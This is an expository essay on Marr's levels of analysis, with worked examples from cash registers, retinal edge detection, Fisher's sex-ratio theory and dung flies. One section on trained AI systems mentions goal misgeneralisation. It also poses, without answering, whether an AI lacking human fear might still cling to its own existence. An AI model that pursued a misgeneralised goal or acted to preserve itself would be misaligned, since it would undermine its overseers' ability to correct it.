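# Marr's levels of analysis: when the problem fixes the outcome, whatever the mechanism

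## Marr's three levels and what it means for a problem to fix an outcome

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of understanding a system that processes information, such as a brain, a pocket calculator or a computer program. The best-known account of them is the first chapter of *Vision* (1982) by David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At the computational level, a researcher works out what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem for its surroundings. At the algorithmic level, the researcher works out how the system represents information and what procedure it follows. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

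Researchers mostly use Marr's levels to keep their questions separate, but the scheme also suggests a way to make predictions. Someone who knows what problem a system solves may be able to predict what it will do without examining its mechanism. This works very well in some cases and fails badly in others, and it is hard to know in advance which to expect.

The scheme began with four levels, which Marr and Poggio (1976) listed in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* as computation, algorithm, mechanism and hardware. A few months later Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, illustrated them with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory and adders will compute the transform step by step, while one with a laser and photographic plates will use optics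 to do it in parallel, but the theory of the transform is the same for both. By 1982 the four levels had become three, and Poggio later proposed a version with seven, so the exact number is not very important. For prediction, the important division is between the top level and all the levels below it.

### The cash register

Marr's own example was the cash register in a supermarket. What it does is add. Why does it add prices, though, and not multiply them? Marr found the answer in what shoppers expect:

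- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something.
- The order in which goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each makes no difference either.
- Buying an item and then returning it for a refund leaves the shopper having spent zero.

Multiplication fails because multiplying the price of a £3 item by zero gives zero. Marr wrote that these conditions define addition by a mathematical theorem, so a machine that satisfies them has to add.

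Marr's rules don't quite single out addition. He labels them as algebraic properties (a zero, commutativity, associativity, inverses), and other operations have all four. Imagine a register that cubes each price, sums the cubes and takes the cube root. Order and grouping make no difference to the total, a free item adds nothing, and refunding a purchase brings the total back to zero. Yet two items at £1 each come to about £1.26. Ruling out this machine takes another requirement, too obvious for Marr to list, that raising an item's price by any amount raises the bill by the same amount. With that rule added, addition is the only operation left. The omission hardly matters for cash registers, but any argument that a problem has only one answer can fail in the same way if the description of the problem is incomplete.

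The shoppers' rules leave the notation, the procedure and the hardware open. The register can hold the number thirty-seven as 37 or, in binary, as 100101; a Roman clerk would have written XXXVII. Each notation makes some things easy and others hard. Powers of ten are obvious in Arabic numerals, powers of two are obvious in binary, and multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. A child adding from right to left and carrying digits may be following the same steps as the transistors in the register. Marr's strangest example is a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoy, a wooden construction set, to play tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) by a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

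Someone could predict the total on the receipt without any of this detail, but would need it to predict how long the machine takes or what it prints when a total has more digits than it can handle.

### What a system does, and why

The computational level is often reduced to a table of inputs and outputs, which leaves out the "why", half of what Marr meant. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, equates the computational level with a "behavioural level", which it describes as the input-output mapping and the goal of the system. A full table of a register's totals would show what the register does, but it would give no reason to expect the same totals from another maker's register. The shoppers' expectations do give a reason, so the "why" lets us predict what machines nobody has examined yet will do.

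Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, make the same point with a circuit in the brainstem that helps to steer the eyes. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, this circuit receives signals that encode how fast the eye should move and puts out signals that encode where the eye should end up. To get from one to the other it performs integration, meaning that it accumulates velocity over time. It has to, because the position of an eye really is the sum of its past movements. A circuit that multiplied its inputs would leave the eye pointing at the wrong place. The reason for the integration lies in how eyes move, which is a fact about what the circuit controls and not about its neurons. (Philosophers still dispute whether an account like this explains anything by itself or merely describes what needs explaining.)

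Bechtel and Shagrir also warn against reading the levels as levels of size, with the whole brain at the top and single cells at the bottom. All three kinds of analysis apply to the same object, at any scale. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) show this by applying all three to a program that plays video games, and then to the part of the program that processes the image on the screen.

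There are also outcomes that the problem does not settle. People can match any colour with a suitable mixture of three primaries, and Marr put this down mainly to the three types of colour receptor in the human eye. Nobody could have worked out the number three from what vision is for. The problem matters more for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Some circuit in the brain must do the flipping, but an account that left out the drawing's two equally good three-dimensional readings would satisfy few people.

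### Multiple realizability

A prediction can carry over from one machine to another because of multiple realizability: different underlying mechanisms can produce the same function or property. Mousetraps, for example, can work in different ways, because what makes something a mousetrap is what it does to mice. The philosopher Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967, arguing that mammals, reptiles and molluscs all seem to feel pain although their brains differ greatly (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). Memory may be another example, since humans rely on the hippocampus for it and bees on structures called mushroom bodies. Sceptics think that functions which could have several mechanisms actually have them less often than philosophers used to assume. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a famous dispute over ferrets whose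 optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but much worse than ordinary ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of a visual cortex. So the function was not quite the same as in ordinary ferrets, and the mechanism differed less than it first seemed to.

### How much a problem can fix

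A computational-level claim is a claim that an outcome follows from the problem being solved, whatever the procedure or hardware. Such claims vary in strength.

Sometimes the problem fixes the behaviour itself. There is one correct total for each basket of shopping, so all working cash registers agree.

More often the problem fixes only some property that all good solutions share. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a player who never loses may open in the centre, in a corner or on an edge, and the task doesn't determine which. But if the opponent is one move from completing a line and the player has no winning move, the player will block. And two players who never lose will always draw. These predictions hold whether the player is a person, a laptop or the Tinkertoy machine.

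The weakest sort of claim is that the problem makes an outcome likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which a pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. The next digit will almost certainly be another 1, because 911 is the emergency number. An observer who knows the pedestrian's goal can predict this immediately, while one who knew only the pedestrian's nerves and muscles would miss the regularity. The caller might still drop the phone, or notice that someone else has already got through. One misdialled call wouldn't refute a claim about what is likely, but one unbeaten tic-tac-toe player who failed to block would refute the claim about all such players.

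It is easy to confuse the best solution to a problem with the solution that a real process finds. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines the computational level by the abstract problem and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level then covers how a system approximates that solution. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the same division. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, this is a real change from Marr, who wanted to describe the function that a system does compute. Researchers who model the mind with probability theory describe the function it *should* compute, and then assume that the real system comes close.

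Procedures meant to solve the same problem can lead to different choices when some of them only approximate the solution. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three procedures for choosing the option with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. A chooser can calculate the averages, pick whatever pays best in the most likely case, or imagine a few outcomes and average those. Suppose the choice is between £9 for certain and a bet that has a 60% chance of paying £10 and otherwise pays nothing. The bet is worth £6 on average, so a chooser who calculates the averages takes the £9. A chooser who considers only the most likely case takes the bet, because in that case it pays £10. A chooser who imagines only a single outcome takes the bet six times out of ten.

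The travelling salesman problem, which Hamrick and Mohamed use as a case study, shows more precisely what can get lost. The task is to find the shortest round trip that visits every town on a map once. Twenty towns allow about 60 quadrillion round trips, and exact methods can take exponentially longer as towns are added, so in practice people often settle for a good route. On a flat map with straight roads, the shortest route never crosses itself. If two legs did cross, the salesman could reconnect their four endpoints without a crossing, and the new route would be shorter because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. This proof applies to every shortest route, however it is found. But a salesman who always drives to the nearest unvisited town can easily end up with a route that crosses itself. Another, who removes every crossing he notices, gets a route without crossings,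 though it may still not be the shortest. So an imperfect solution can keep a feature of the ideal one, provided that the process that found it favoured that feature.

Another difficulty is that somebody has to decide what the problem is. Rational analysis, a method developed by the psychologist John Anderson, predicts behaviour from the best response to a task. Researchers who use it often find that people depart from the supposed optimum. Zednik reports in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* that researchers then often adjust their description of the task until the optimum fits the data. Some critics call this fitting a model after the fact, while defenders regard it as an efficient way to discover what the task really was. Either way, a prediction counts for more if the researchers described the problem before seeing the data.

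### Systems that people train

People write down part of an AI system's problem, what training should optimise, before the system exists. Ku and colleagues regard this as the great attraction of the computational level for understanding AI, because the systems' inner workings are obscure.

Most current AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected processing units, loosely inspired by the neurons in a brain. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. The network takes in numbers that represent a text or an image, each unit combines the numbers it receives according to the weights, and the network produces an output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output, so no programmer writes the procedure that the finished network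 follows.

The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the model to increase or decrease. For a language model, the main one is error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is about 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Developers call training on this objective pre-training. Afterwards they refine the model, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

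A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from its observations and, if it has been given one, its goal. DQN, a program Hamrick and Mohamed discuss, learned to choose actions in Atari games from what it observed, and was trained to get the highest reward. Critics complained that DQN did not really know what a paddle or a ball was in the game Breakout. Hamrick and Mohamed answer that, at the computational level, DQN's task was only to collect reward, not to learn about objects. This leaves open whether a policy can score well without something that amounts to knowledge of the ball.

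The written objective does not determine what the trained network will do. Bengio and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when a system learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new situations. So "the problem the AI solves" can mean either the objective the developers wrote or the one the trained network in effect pursues. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, doubts that the levels can be cleanly separated in such systems, since what a neural network can compute often depends on its architecture and learning rule. A manufacturer can change a cash register's chips without changing its arithmetic, but a change at a lower level of a neural network may alter which solution training finds.

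Many arguments about AI point to something humans do, name the mechanism behind it, observe that an AI lacks that mechanism, and conclude that the AI is unlikely to do the same. A difference used in this way is called a mechanistic disanalogy. Marr responded to an early one, the objection that brains work in parallel and computers work serially. He replied that this is only a difference between algorithms, and that a programmer can rewrite anything parallel in serial form, so it gives no reason to think that a computer could not perform the same tasks. His reply is hard to fault as an answer about what computers *could* do, but it is not enough for forecasts about AI, which are usually about what a particular system *will* do after training.

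People cling to life partly because evolution gave them fear. A neural network has no adrenal glands and no ancestors that had to escape predators. If an AI lacks the mechanism that produces an outcome in humans, how much less likely, if at all, should we consider that outcome in the AI?

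## Edge detection in the eye: Marr's own example

Marr used the cash register to illustrate his levels, but he devised them for the study of vision. He and his student Ellen Hildreth applied all three to finding the edges in an image. In *Theory of Edge Detection* (1980), they treated the light reaching the eye as a grid of brightness values and asked how a system could get from those values to the outlines of objects.

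### From brightness to edges

An abrupt change in brightness usually has a physical cause, such as one surface ending in front of another, a surface bending or changing colour, or a shadow falling across it. Marr and Hildreth pointed out that all these causes are local. The visual world consists of contours, creases, scratches and shadows, and rarely of ripples that spread over a whole area and add together. A system that marks abrupt changes in brightness will therefore mostly mark something real, and this argument is the computational level of the theory.

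The procedure is to blur the image, take the second derivative of the brightness (the rate at which its slope changes) and mark the places where the result changes sign. Take a row of six points with brightness 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, and the differences between those are 0, 10, -10, 0. The edge lies where the sign changes between 10 and -10, which Marr and Hildreth called a zero-crossing. It falls between the third and fourth points. Under a lamp twice as bright, the second differences become 0, 20, -20, 0 and the zero-crossing stays in the same place. Gradual shading, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, gives second differences of zero throughout and so produces no edge.

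Noise can make this method find false edges. If a speck changes the second point from 0 to 1, the second differences become -2, 11, -10, 0, and a false edge appears between the second and third points. Blurring the image first smooths out such specks. A heavy blur leaves only large features, such as soft shadows, while a light one keeps fine detail. No single amount suits both, so Marr and Hildreth used several.

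Marr and Hildreth's blur replaces each point with an average of its neighbourhood, weighted by a Gaussian (a bell curve). They wanted a filter that kept only a narrow range of spatial frequencies, so that changes in the blurred image would all be of roughly one scale. They also wanted it to use only nearby points, because the causes of edges are local. These demands conflict, and the Gaussian is the one curve that best reconciles them. When they tried a filter strictly limited to a narrow band of frequencies, strong edges produced echoes, extra lines that matched nothing in the scene.

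In a two-dimensional image, brightness can change in any direction. Marr and Hildreth dealt with this by using the Laplacian, which adds the second derivatives along two perpendicular directions and gives the same answer however the image is turned. Blurring and taking the Laplacian then combine into a single filter, ∇²G:

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴)(1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the filter's centre and σ is the width of the blur. The filter has one sign within √2σ of the centre and the opposite sign beyond that, so its output depends on how a spot differs from its surroundings.

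In *Vision*, Marr (1982) would not call a zero-crossing an edge until he could say what it represented in the physical world. He reasoned that if zero-crossings from filters of at least two sizes coincide in position and orientation, a single physical cause has probably produced them. Marr applied this rule to a portrait of Abraham Lincoln that Leon Harmon had reduced to coarse square blocks. He proposed that large filters pick up the face all along, but the edges found by the small filters account for what the large ones detect, which is why viewers see only the blocks unless they squint or defocus the picture. When Harmon and Bela Julesz removed the middle range of spatial frequencies, the two sets of edges no longer matched, and people saw Lincoln behind a grid.

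### Cells that compare centre and surround

The retina sends its output to the brain through ganglion cells, each of which responds to light in a small patch of the image. Light in the middle of the patch excites an "on-centre" cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, while "off-centre" cells respond the opposite way. Physiologists in the 1960s had described this pattern as a narrow Gaussian minus a wide one. Marr and Hildreth calculated that such a difference best approximates ∇²G when the wide curve is about 1.6 times as wide as the narrow one. Experiments on human vision had given an estimate of 1.75 for this ratio.

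If an on-centre cell and a neighbouring off-centre cell are both active, a zero-crossing lies between them. A third cell that fires only when both are active would detect it, and a row of such pairs would detect a short line at a particular angle. Marr and Hildreth proposed that some cells in the visual cortex work in roughly this way. An electronic chip can apply the same filter as the retina. Graham Nudd, an engineer at Hughes Research Laboratories, built one for Marr's group that runs at television speed, and Marr printed its circuit diagram next to the filter's formula and a cross-section of a retina.

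Marr thought that studying anatomy and physiology alone would never reveal why the cells respond as they do, just as studying feathers alone would never explain flight. But Stephen Kuffler had described the arrangement of centre and surround in 1953, and Marr and Hildreth acknowledged that findings about mammals had inspired their approach. Their theory explained facts they already knew, which is weaker evidence than successfully predicting them. Critics say much the same about Bayesian models of behaviour.

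The problem doesn't require second derivatives, either. In the row of six points, the first differences peak exactly where the zero-crossing is. Marr preferred the Laplacian because a system using first derivatives would have to measure the slope in two directions and combine the results, which takes more computation. So the task determines where the edge is, but the shape of the filter also depends on an assumption about what the machinery can compute easily.

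The theory has had a mixed history since. Shimon Ullman, another of Marr's students, wrote in a 2009 foreword to *Vision* that the approach had been incorporated into the Canny edge detector, a popular tool in computer vision. *Zero-crossing detectors in primary visual cortex?* reports cells in the visual cortex whose spatial organisation resembles what the theory requires. Ullman was more cautious about the biology, noting that many physiologists still treated this part of the cortex as a bank of oriented filters, that higher areas affected it more than Marr had supposed, and that researchers were almost as far from fully understanding its computations as they had been thirty years earlier.

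### What the "why" adds

Philosophers disagree about which parts of this theory belong to the computational level. Frances Egan includes only the mathematics. As Shagrir and Bechtel explain in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Egan takes the theory to specify a function, ∇²G applied to an array of numbers, and thinks it doesn't matter to the theory that the numbers stand for light. She treats talk of light and edges as a gloss that connects the mathematics to what we wanted explained. Egan is right that the function doesn't depend on light. If the same circuit were given air temperatures from across a map, it would compute the same function and mark something like weather fronts.

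Shagrir and Bechtel accept this as an account of *what* the retina computes, but they think it doesn't explain *why* that computation suits the task. The filter finds edges only because brightness in our surroundings tends to change sharply at the boundaries of objects. Shagrir had proposed in 2010 that a computation is appropriate to a task when its mathematical description matches a relevant feature of the environment. Here, sign changes in the filter's output correspond to sharp changes in reflected light.

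Stereo vision, which Marr studied with Poggio, shows that a computation's success can depend on the environment. To judge depth, the brain has to match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. Four points in each image allow 16 pairs, of which only four are correct. Marr and Poggio's solution matches each point with only one other and assumes that depth varies smoothly almost everywhere. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world where objects have spiky surfaces. The smoothness assumption would fail there, and the same computation would no longer find the right matches.

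Egan's version is enough to predict how a retina that computes the function will respond to any image. The environmental reason, like the shoppers' expectations in the cash register example, applies even to eyes and cameras that nobody has examined, provided they have to find objects in surroundings like ours. It also gives some idea of when the method will fail, such as when a moth rests on bark of the same shade and no change in brightness marks its boundary.

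### Another problem for the same cells

All this assumes that ganglion cells are there to help find edges. Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, proposed that their purpose is instead to reduce redundancy in the signal. Neighbouring points in a natural image usually have similar brightness, so an eye that sent every value separately would waste much of its capacity.

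In *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, Atick (1992) measures the waste, or redundancy, as R = 1 − H/C, where H is the average information in a message and C is the most the channel could carry. Suppose a source produces four symbols with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. They carry 1.75 bits each on average, so a code that uses two bits for every symbol has a redundancy of 12.5%. A code with shorter labels for the more common symbols can remove this redundancy.

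Comparing centre with surround saves capacity too. In a uniform patch, such as 10, 10, 10, 10, both second differences are zero, so nothing needs to be sent. The filter responds strongly only where a point's value is hard to predict from its neighbours, which is also where edges tend to be. An eye built to find edges and an eye built to save capacity could therefore contain much the same cells, so finding such cells doesn't show which problem they solve.

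Noise helps distinguish the two accounts. When a signal is noisy, some redundancy is useful, because agreement between neighbours is evidence of what is there. The best encoding therefore depends on the amount of noise, and Atick and Redlich found that their solution matched measurements of the retina at all noise levels. This result favours efficient coding, because Marr and Hildreth's derivation of their filter has no term for noise.

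Later evidence has been less favourable to efficient coding. Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005) noted that nobody had directly tested how efficient the retina's code is. Tests of whether the retina removes correlations had mostly used simplified stimuli, such as still images, whereas real eyes constantly jump from point to point. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, recorded from marmoset retinas during natural videos that included these jumps, and found that the output was redundant. Efficient coding can be at most part of what the retina does.

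What problem a system solves is thus an empirical question, and Shagrir and Bechtel criticise Marr for treating it almost as if reflection alone could settle it. They cite research on animal heat, which physiologists tried to explain for a hundred years before realising, around 1930, that it was a waste product and not a source of energy for work. The criticism is a little harsh, because Marr decided that vision was mainly about shape after a lecture by Elizabeth Warrington. She described patients with brain damage who could not name an object but could still show that they had grasped its shape, even from an unusual angle. Marr also recognised that other animals use vision for different purposes. A housefly chases small moving patches and lands when its view expands fast enough, and he doubted that it represents surfaces at all.

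Studying the mechanism can also change researchers' ideas about the problem. Shagrir and Bechtel give the example of two pathways in the brain, one for identifying objects and the other for locating them or guiding action. The discovery of these pathways led researchers to divide vision into two tasks that they had previously treated as one.

### Is a computational account only a sketch?

Some philosophers doubt that the computational level explains anything independently of the mechanism. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that accounts at Marr's upper two levels are sketches of mechanisms, to be completed by filling in the missing parts. In the same year, David Kaplan and Craver proposed a requirement for explanatory models, which Zednik quotes in full. A model may leave out details of the mechanism, but its variables must correspond to parts, activities or organisation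 in the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts.

The case for this requirement is strongest when two mechanisms compute the same function. One device might apply ∇²G by subtracting a surround from a centre, while another gets identical outputs by taking the Fourier transform of the image, rescaling each frequency and transforming the result back. Cutting the inhibitory connections in the first device would make it merely blur the image, but the second has no such connections. The formula fits both devices, so a doctor or an engineer cannot predict from it what a particular fault will do. A mechanist can add that the formula helps explain the retina only because its terms map onto real parts, with the narrow Gaussian standing for the excitatory centre and the wide one for the inhibitory surround.

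Some useful models break the rule. Zednik discusses a model of object recognition in which some links transmit signals infinitely fast, which no brain could do. He expects researchers to replace these links when they need to account for details like reaction times, so he thinks the rule still guides research even when a model breaks it.

Shagrir and Bechtel make a different objection, that a description of the wiring can show how light on the retina leads to activity in the cortex, but not why that activity has to do with edges rather than, for example, colour. The answer depends on how brightness changes at the boundaries of objects. Those boundaries are outside the eye, so completing the sketch of the eye's parts would never supply the answer. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta made a similar argument in 2014, using efficient coding as an example. Many different circuits can carry out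 the same neural computation. Its usefulness for processing information explains why it is present, and the details of any one circuit reveal little about that usefulness.

Marr's work on stereo vision gives them some support. Experiments on human viewers convinced him and Poggio that their first matching algorithm, published in 1976, was not the one the brain uses, and by 1979 they had developed another. Marr stressed that the computational theory was the same for both. If the theory had been a sketch of the first algorithm, rejecting that algorithm should have meant rejecting the theory too.

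The replies show that describing the retina's wiring leaves a question about the retina unanswered. They don't show that anyone has answered it correctly, and the kind of answer they defend includes both Marr's and Atick and Redlich's. Mechanists can also accept much of the argument, since Zednik already counts a mechanism's surroundings as part of a mechanistic explanation. To that extent, the dispute is about what to call an explanation. The link between brightness and boundaries is a good reason to expect a system that finds objects in ordinary images to be sensitive to sharp changes in brightness, whatever it is made of. Predicting how a particular eye will respond to an injury or a drug still requires knowledge of its circuits.

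## The sex ratio: explaining an outcome as an equilibrium

Most species with separate sexes produce roughly as many males as females, even though one male can often fertilise many females and a herd with fewer males could raise more young on the same food. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930. It starts from a problem that every parent faces, which is how to divide its effort between sons and daughters, and it leaves out chromosomes and hormones. Fisher's argument includes a process, natural selection, that pushes a population towards the predicted outcome, whereas Marr and Hildreth's theory of edges did not explain how eyes came to have a suitable filter.

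### Fisher's argument

Suppose a species has fewer sons than daughters. Every member of the next generation has one father and one mother, so the sons as a group will have as many offspring as the daughters. Since there are fewer sons, the average son has more offspring than the average daughter. Parents who tend to produce sons therefore get more grandchildren, and if their offspring inherit the tendency, sons become more common. The advantage shrinks as the numbers even out, and it reverses if sons become the majority.

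According to Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, Carl Düsing had put this into algebra in 1884. If m males and f females together produce N offspring, the average male has N/m offspring and the average female has N/f. With 25 males, 75 females and 300 offspring, males average 12 offspring each and females average 4.

The same reasoning gives a score for any mother. Let s be the fraction of sons among her offspring and s* the fraction in the population as a whole. Her fitness, measured here in grandchildren, is proportional to

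w = (1 − s)/(1 − s*) + s/s*

The first term counts grandchildren through her daughters, and the second counts those through her sons. When a quarter of the population's offspring are sons, a typical mother scores 0.75/0.75 + 0.25/0.25 = 2. A mutant who has only sons scores 1/0.25 = 4, so her genes spread. At s* = 0.5 the formula becomes 2(1 − s) + 2s, which equals 2 for every value of s.

Once the sexes are equally common, a mother with only sons does as well as a mother with only daughters, so the problem fixes the population's sex ratio but not each family's. Every mother could have half sons and half daughters, or half the mothers could have only sons and the other half only daughters.

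Charles Darwin published much of this argument in the first edition of *The Descent of Man* (1871) but removed it from the second. Osborne (1996), in *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio*, searched for the reason but found no direct evidence. Sober suggests that Darwin may have removed the argument because his version depended on monogamy. Surplus males are useless if every female takes a single mate, but Darwin knew of many species that are not monogamous. Düsing avoided this difficulty by using averages. If one male out of ten fathers all 40 young in a herd, the males still average four each.

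Fisher also accounted for the resources needed to raise offspring. Selection equalises parents' total investment in each sex, so the numbers of sons and daughters are equal only if a son requires as much investment as a daughter. If a son requires C₁ and a daughter C₂, the equilibrium fraction of sons is C₂/(C₁ + C₂). Sons that require twice as much investment as daughters should therefore make up a third of the offspring.

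Fisher's argument may explain why slightly more boys than girls are born. In 1710 John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, examined 82 years of London christening records, found more boys than girls every year, and credited divine providence. On Fisher's account, if boys die more often while their parents are still looking after them, the average newborn boy receives less care in total than the average newborn girl. Equal total care for each sex then requires a slight excess of boys at birth.

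### Why the history doesn't matter

We can use Fisher's argument to explain today's sex ratio without reconstructing the ratio a thousand years ago and everything that has changed it since. A population that starts with 10% sons and another that starts with 80% should both end up with 50% sons, if sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, named this kind of account. An equilibrium explanation shows that a system would have reached the same state "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired". Someone who learned a population's true history would know more about it, but might miss that the history made no difference to its final state.

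Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* describes Sober's distinction between a global equilibrium, which a system reaches from any starting point, and a local one, which it reaches only from a certain range of starting points. Fisher's sex-ratio equilibrium is close to global. The exceptions are populations entirely of one sex, which cannot reproduce.

In mammals, the even ratio also has a much more immediate explanation. About half of a father's sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, and the sperm that fertilises the egg determines the sex. Whether such a mechanism leaves anything to explain was already debated in the eighteenth century. Nicolas Bernoulli answered Arbuthnot that births behave like chance events with a probability of 18/35 for a boy. Abraham de Moivre replied that if someone showed us dice with 18 white faces and 17 black ones, we would still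 ask who had made them. Sober calls the two kinds of explanation proximate and ultimate. The chromosomes provide the proximate explanation of the even ratio, and Fisher's argument is a candidate for the ultimate one, which is why evolution has kept a mechanism that produces that ratio.

Fisher's theory is only a candidate explanation, because X and Y chromosomes would produce roughly equal numbers of males and females even if he were wrong. An even ratio in cattle or humans is therefore weak evidence for it. Looking for families that pass on a tendency towards sons won't settle the matter either, because the overall ratio can be even whether parents' inherited tendencies differ greatly or not at all. Better evidence comes from animals whose mothers can control the sex of their young, especially where the theory predicts an uneven ratio.

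### Wasps whose sons compete with their brothers

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out such a prediction in 1967. He knew that many insects produce far more females than males, and considered a parasitic wasp whose young hatch inside a host and mate with one another there. The mated daughters fly off to find new hosts. If only one mother has laid eggs in the host, her sons compete only with one another, so she does best by producing just enough sons to fertilise all her daughters.

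With n mothers on the host, a mother gains from her own daughters and from every daughter, hers or a rival's, that her sons fertilise. If the other mothers produce a fraction s* of sons, her score is

w = (1 − s) + [s/(s + (n − 1)s*)] × [(1 − s) + (n − 1)(1 − s*)]

The first square bracket is her sons' share of the matings, and the second is the number of daughters available to them. Producing more sons raises the share but lowers the number. The fraction that no rival strategy can beat is

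s = (n − 1)/(2n)

This gives 0 for one mother, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters. It gives 25% for two mothers, 40% for five and 45% for ten, and approaches Fisher's 50% as n grows.

An example of Sober's shows how selection can favour daughters even though mothers who produce more sons do better in every nest they share with mothers who produce fewer. Two mothers lay ten eggs each in one host. An "Even" mother has five sons and five daughters, while a "Biased" one has one son and nine daughters. Every daughter will lay ten eggs, so a nest of two Evens produces 100 grandchildren, a mixed nest 140 and a nest of two Biased mothers 180. If we count grandchildren through sons as well as daughters, the Even mother in a mixed nest gets about 167 and the Biased mother about 113, because the Even mother has five of the six sons. Biased mothers still spread, whether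 they are rare or common. A rare Biased mother among Evens gets 113 grandchildren, while Evens who share with each other get 100 each, and a rare Even among Biased mothers gets 167, while Biased mothers who share with each other get 180 each.

The wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, which lays its eggs in fly pupae, is a good test. Fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons, so a mother can adjust the ratio egg by egg. Roughly one in ten of a lone mother's offspring is a son, and the proportion of sons rises as more mothers share the host. The ratio therefore changes with the problem, even within one species in the same laboratory, which would not happen if chromosomes determined sex at random with fixed odds.

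Even here the genetics affects the exact number. Because male wasps come from unfertilised eggs, inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons. Allowing for this lowers the prediction for two mothers from 25% sons to about 21%. Hamilton's simple formula gets the direction and rough size of the bias right without this detail.

### Genes that distort the ratio

The prediction also depends on how the gene is inherited. Hamilton also let the wasps in his model carry different types of Y chromosome, each producing its own proportion of sons, as Discover describes. A Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so the term for a mother's own daughters drops out of the score. The unbeatable fraction becomes (n − 1)/n, twice what it was. With ten mothers on a host, a gene on an ordinary chromosome does best with 45% sons, while a gene on the Y does best with 90%.

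In a large population that mates at random, the best fraction of males for the Y chromosome is close to 100%. If a mutant Y gets into nine out of ten of a male's offspring instead of five, it will spread even as females become scarce, because each male that carries it still passes on more copies of his Y than his rivals do of theirs. If nothing stops it, the species runs out of females and dies out. Fisher's pressure still acts in the meantime. If a gene that suppresses the mutant Y happens to arise on another chromosome in time, it will spread because it helps to produce the rarer sex.

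Such genes exist. Some *Nasonia* males carry an extra chromosome that destroys the rest of the father's chromosomes in the fertilised egg. The egg then develops into a son instead of a daughter, and the son inherits the extra chromosome.

Fisher's result therefore depends on an assumption about the mechanism, namely that the genes controlling the sex ratio pass through sons and daughters alike. "The parent's problem" is a good description of what selection solves only if that assumption holds. When a gene on the Y chromosome controls the ratio, both the problem and its answer change.

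### Dung flies and what a model has to get right

The sex ratio is an unusually tidy case. In a messier case, the biologist G. A. Parker tried to explain why dung flies copulate for as long as they do. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, uses Parker's example to work out what this kind of explanation requires.

Female dung flies mate with several males, and Parker found that the second of two males fertilises about 80% of the eggs. After copulating, the male guards the female for a while and then searches for another. Guarding and searching take 156 minutes on average, so if he copulates for c minutes, the whole cycle takes 156 + c minutes. Copulating for longer fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds fewer than the one before. Parker measured this relationship and calculated the value of c that maximises the eggs fertilised per minute over the whole cycle. He predicted 41 minutes,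 and real flies averaged 36.

The prediction is 14% too high, but a male loses very little by leaving early. If returns diminish along a simple exponential curve and the best time to stop is 41 minutes, a male that stops at 36 fertilises eggs only about half a percent more slowly. Selection against stopping at 36 would therefore be very weak, so the model can't be expected to predict the exact minute. A rival theory that predicted 35 or 45 minutes would also be hard to rule out on this evidence alone.

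Parker could ignore the fly's nervous system and whatever it uses to time itself, but he needed its reproductive biology to define the problem. The curve and the 80% are facts about reproductive mechanisms, and they came from experiments.

Rice sets two requirements for such a model. It must accurately represent the important constraints and trade-offs, which here are the limited time and the diminishing returns. There must also be good reason to expect the system to reach the optimum, since showing that a strategy is best doesn't explain why organisms follow it. For the flies, this means that a higher fertilisation rate must increase fitness, and that chance and genetics must not keep the population away from the best duration. The distorting Y chromosome violates the second requirement. Fisher's trade-off between sons and daughters remains, but selection no longer leads to the equilibrium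 he calculated.

### Are these explanations causal?

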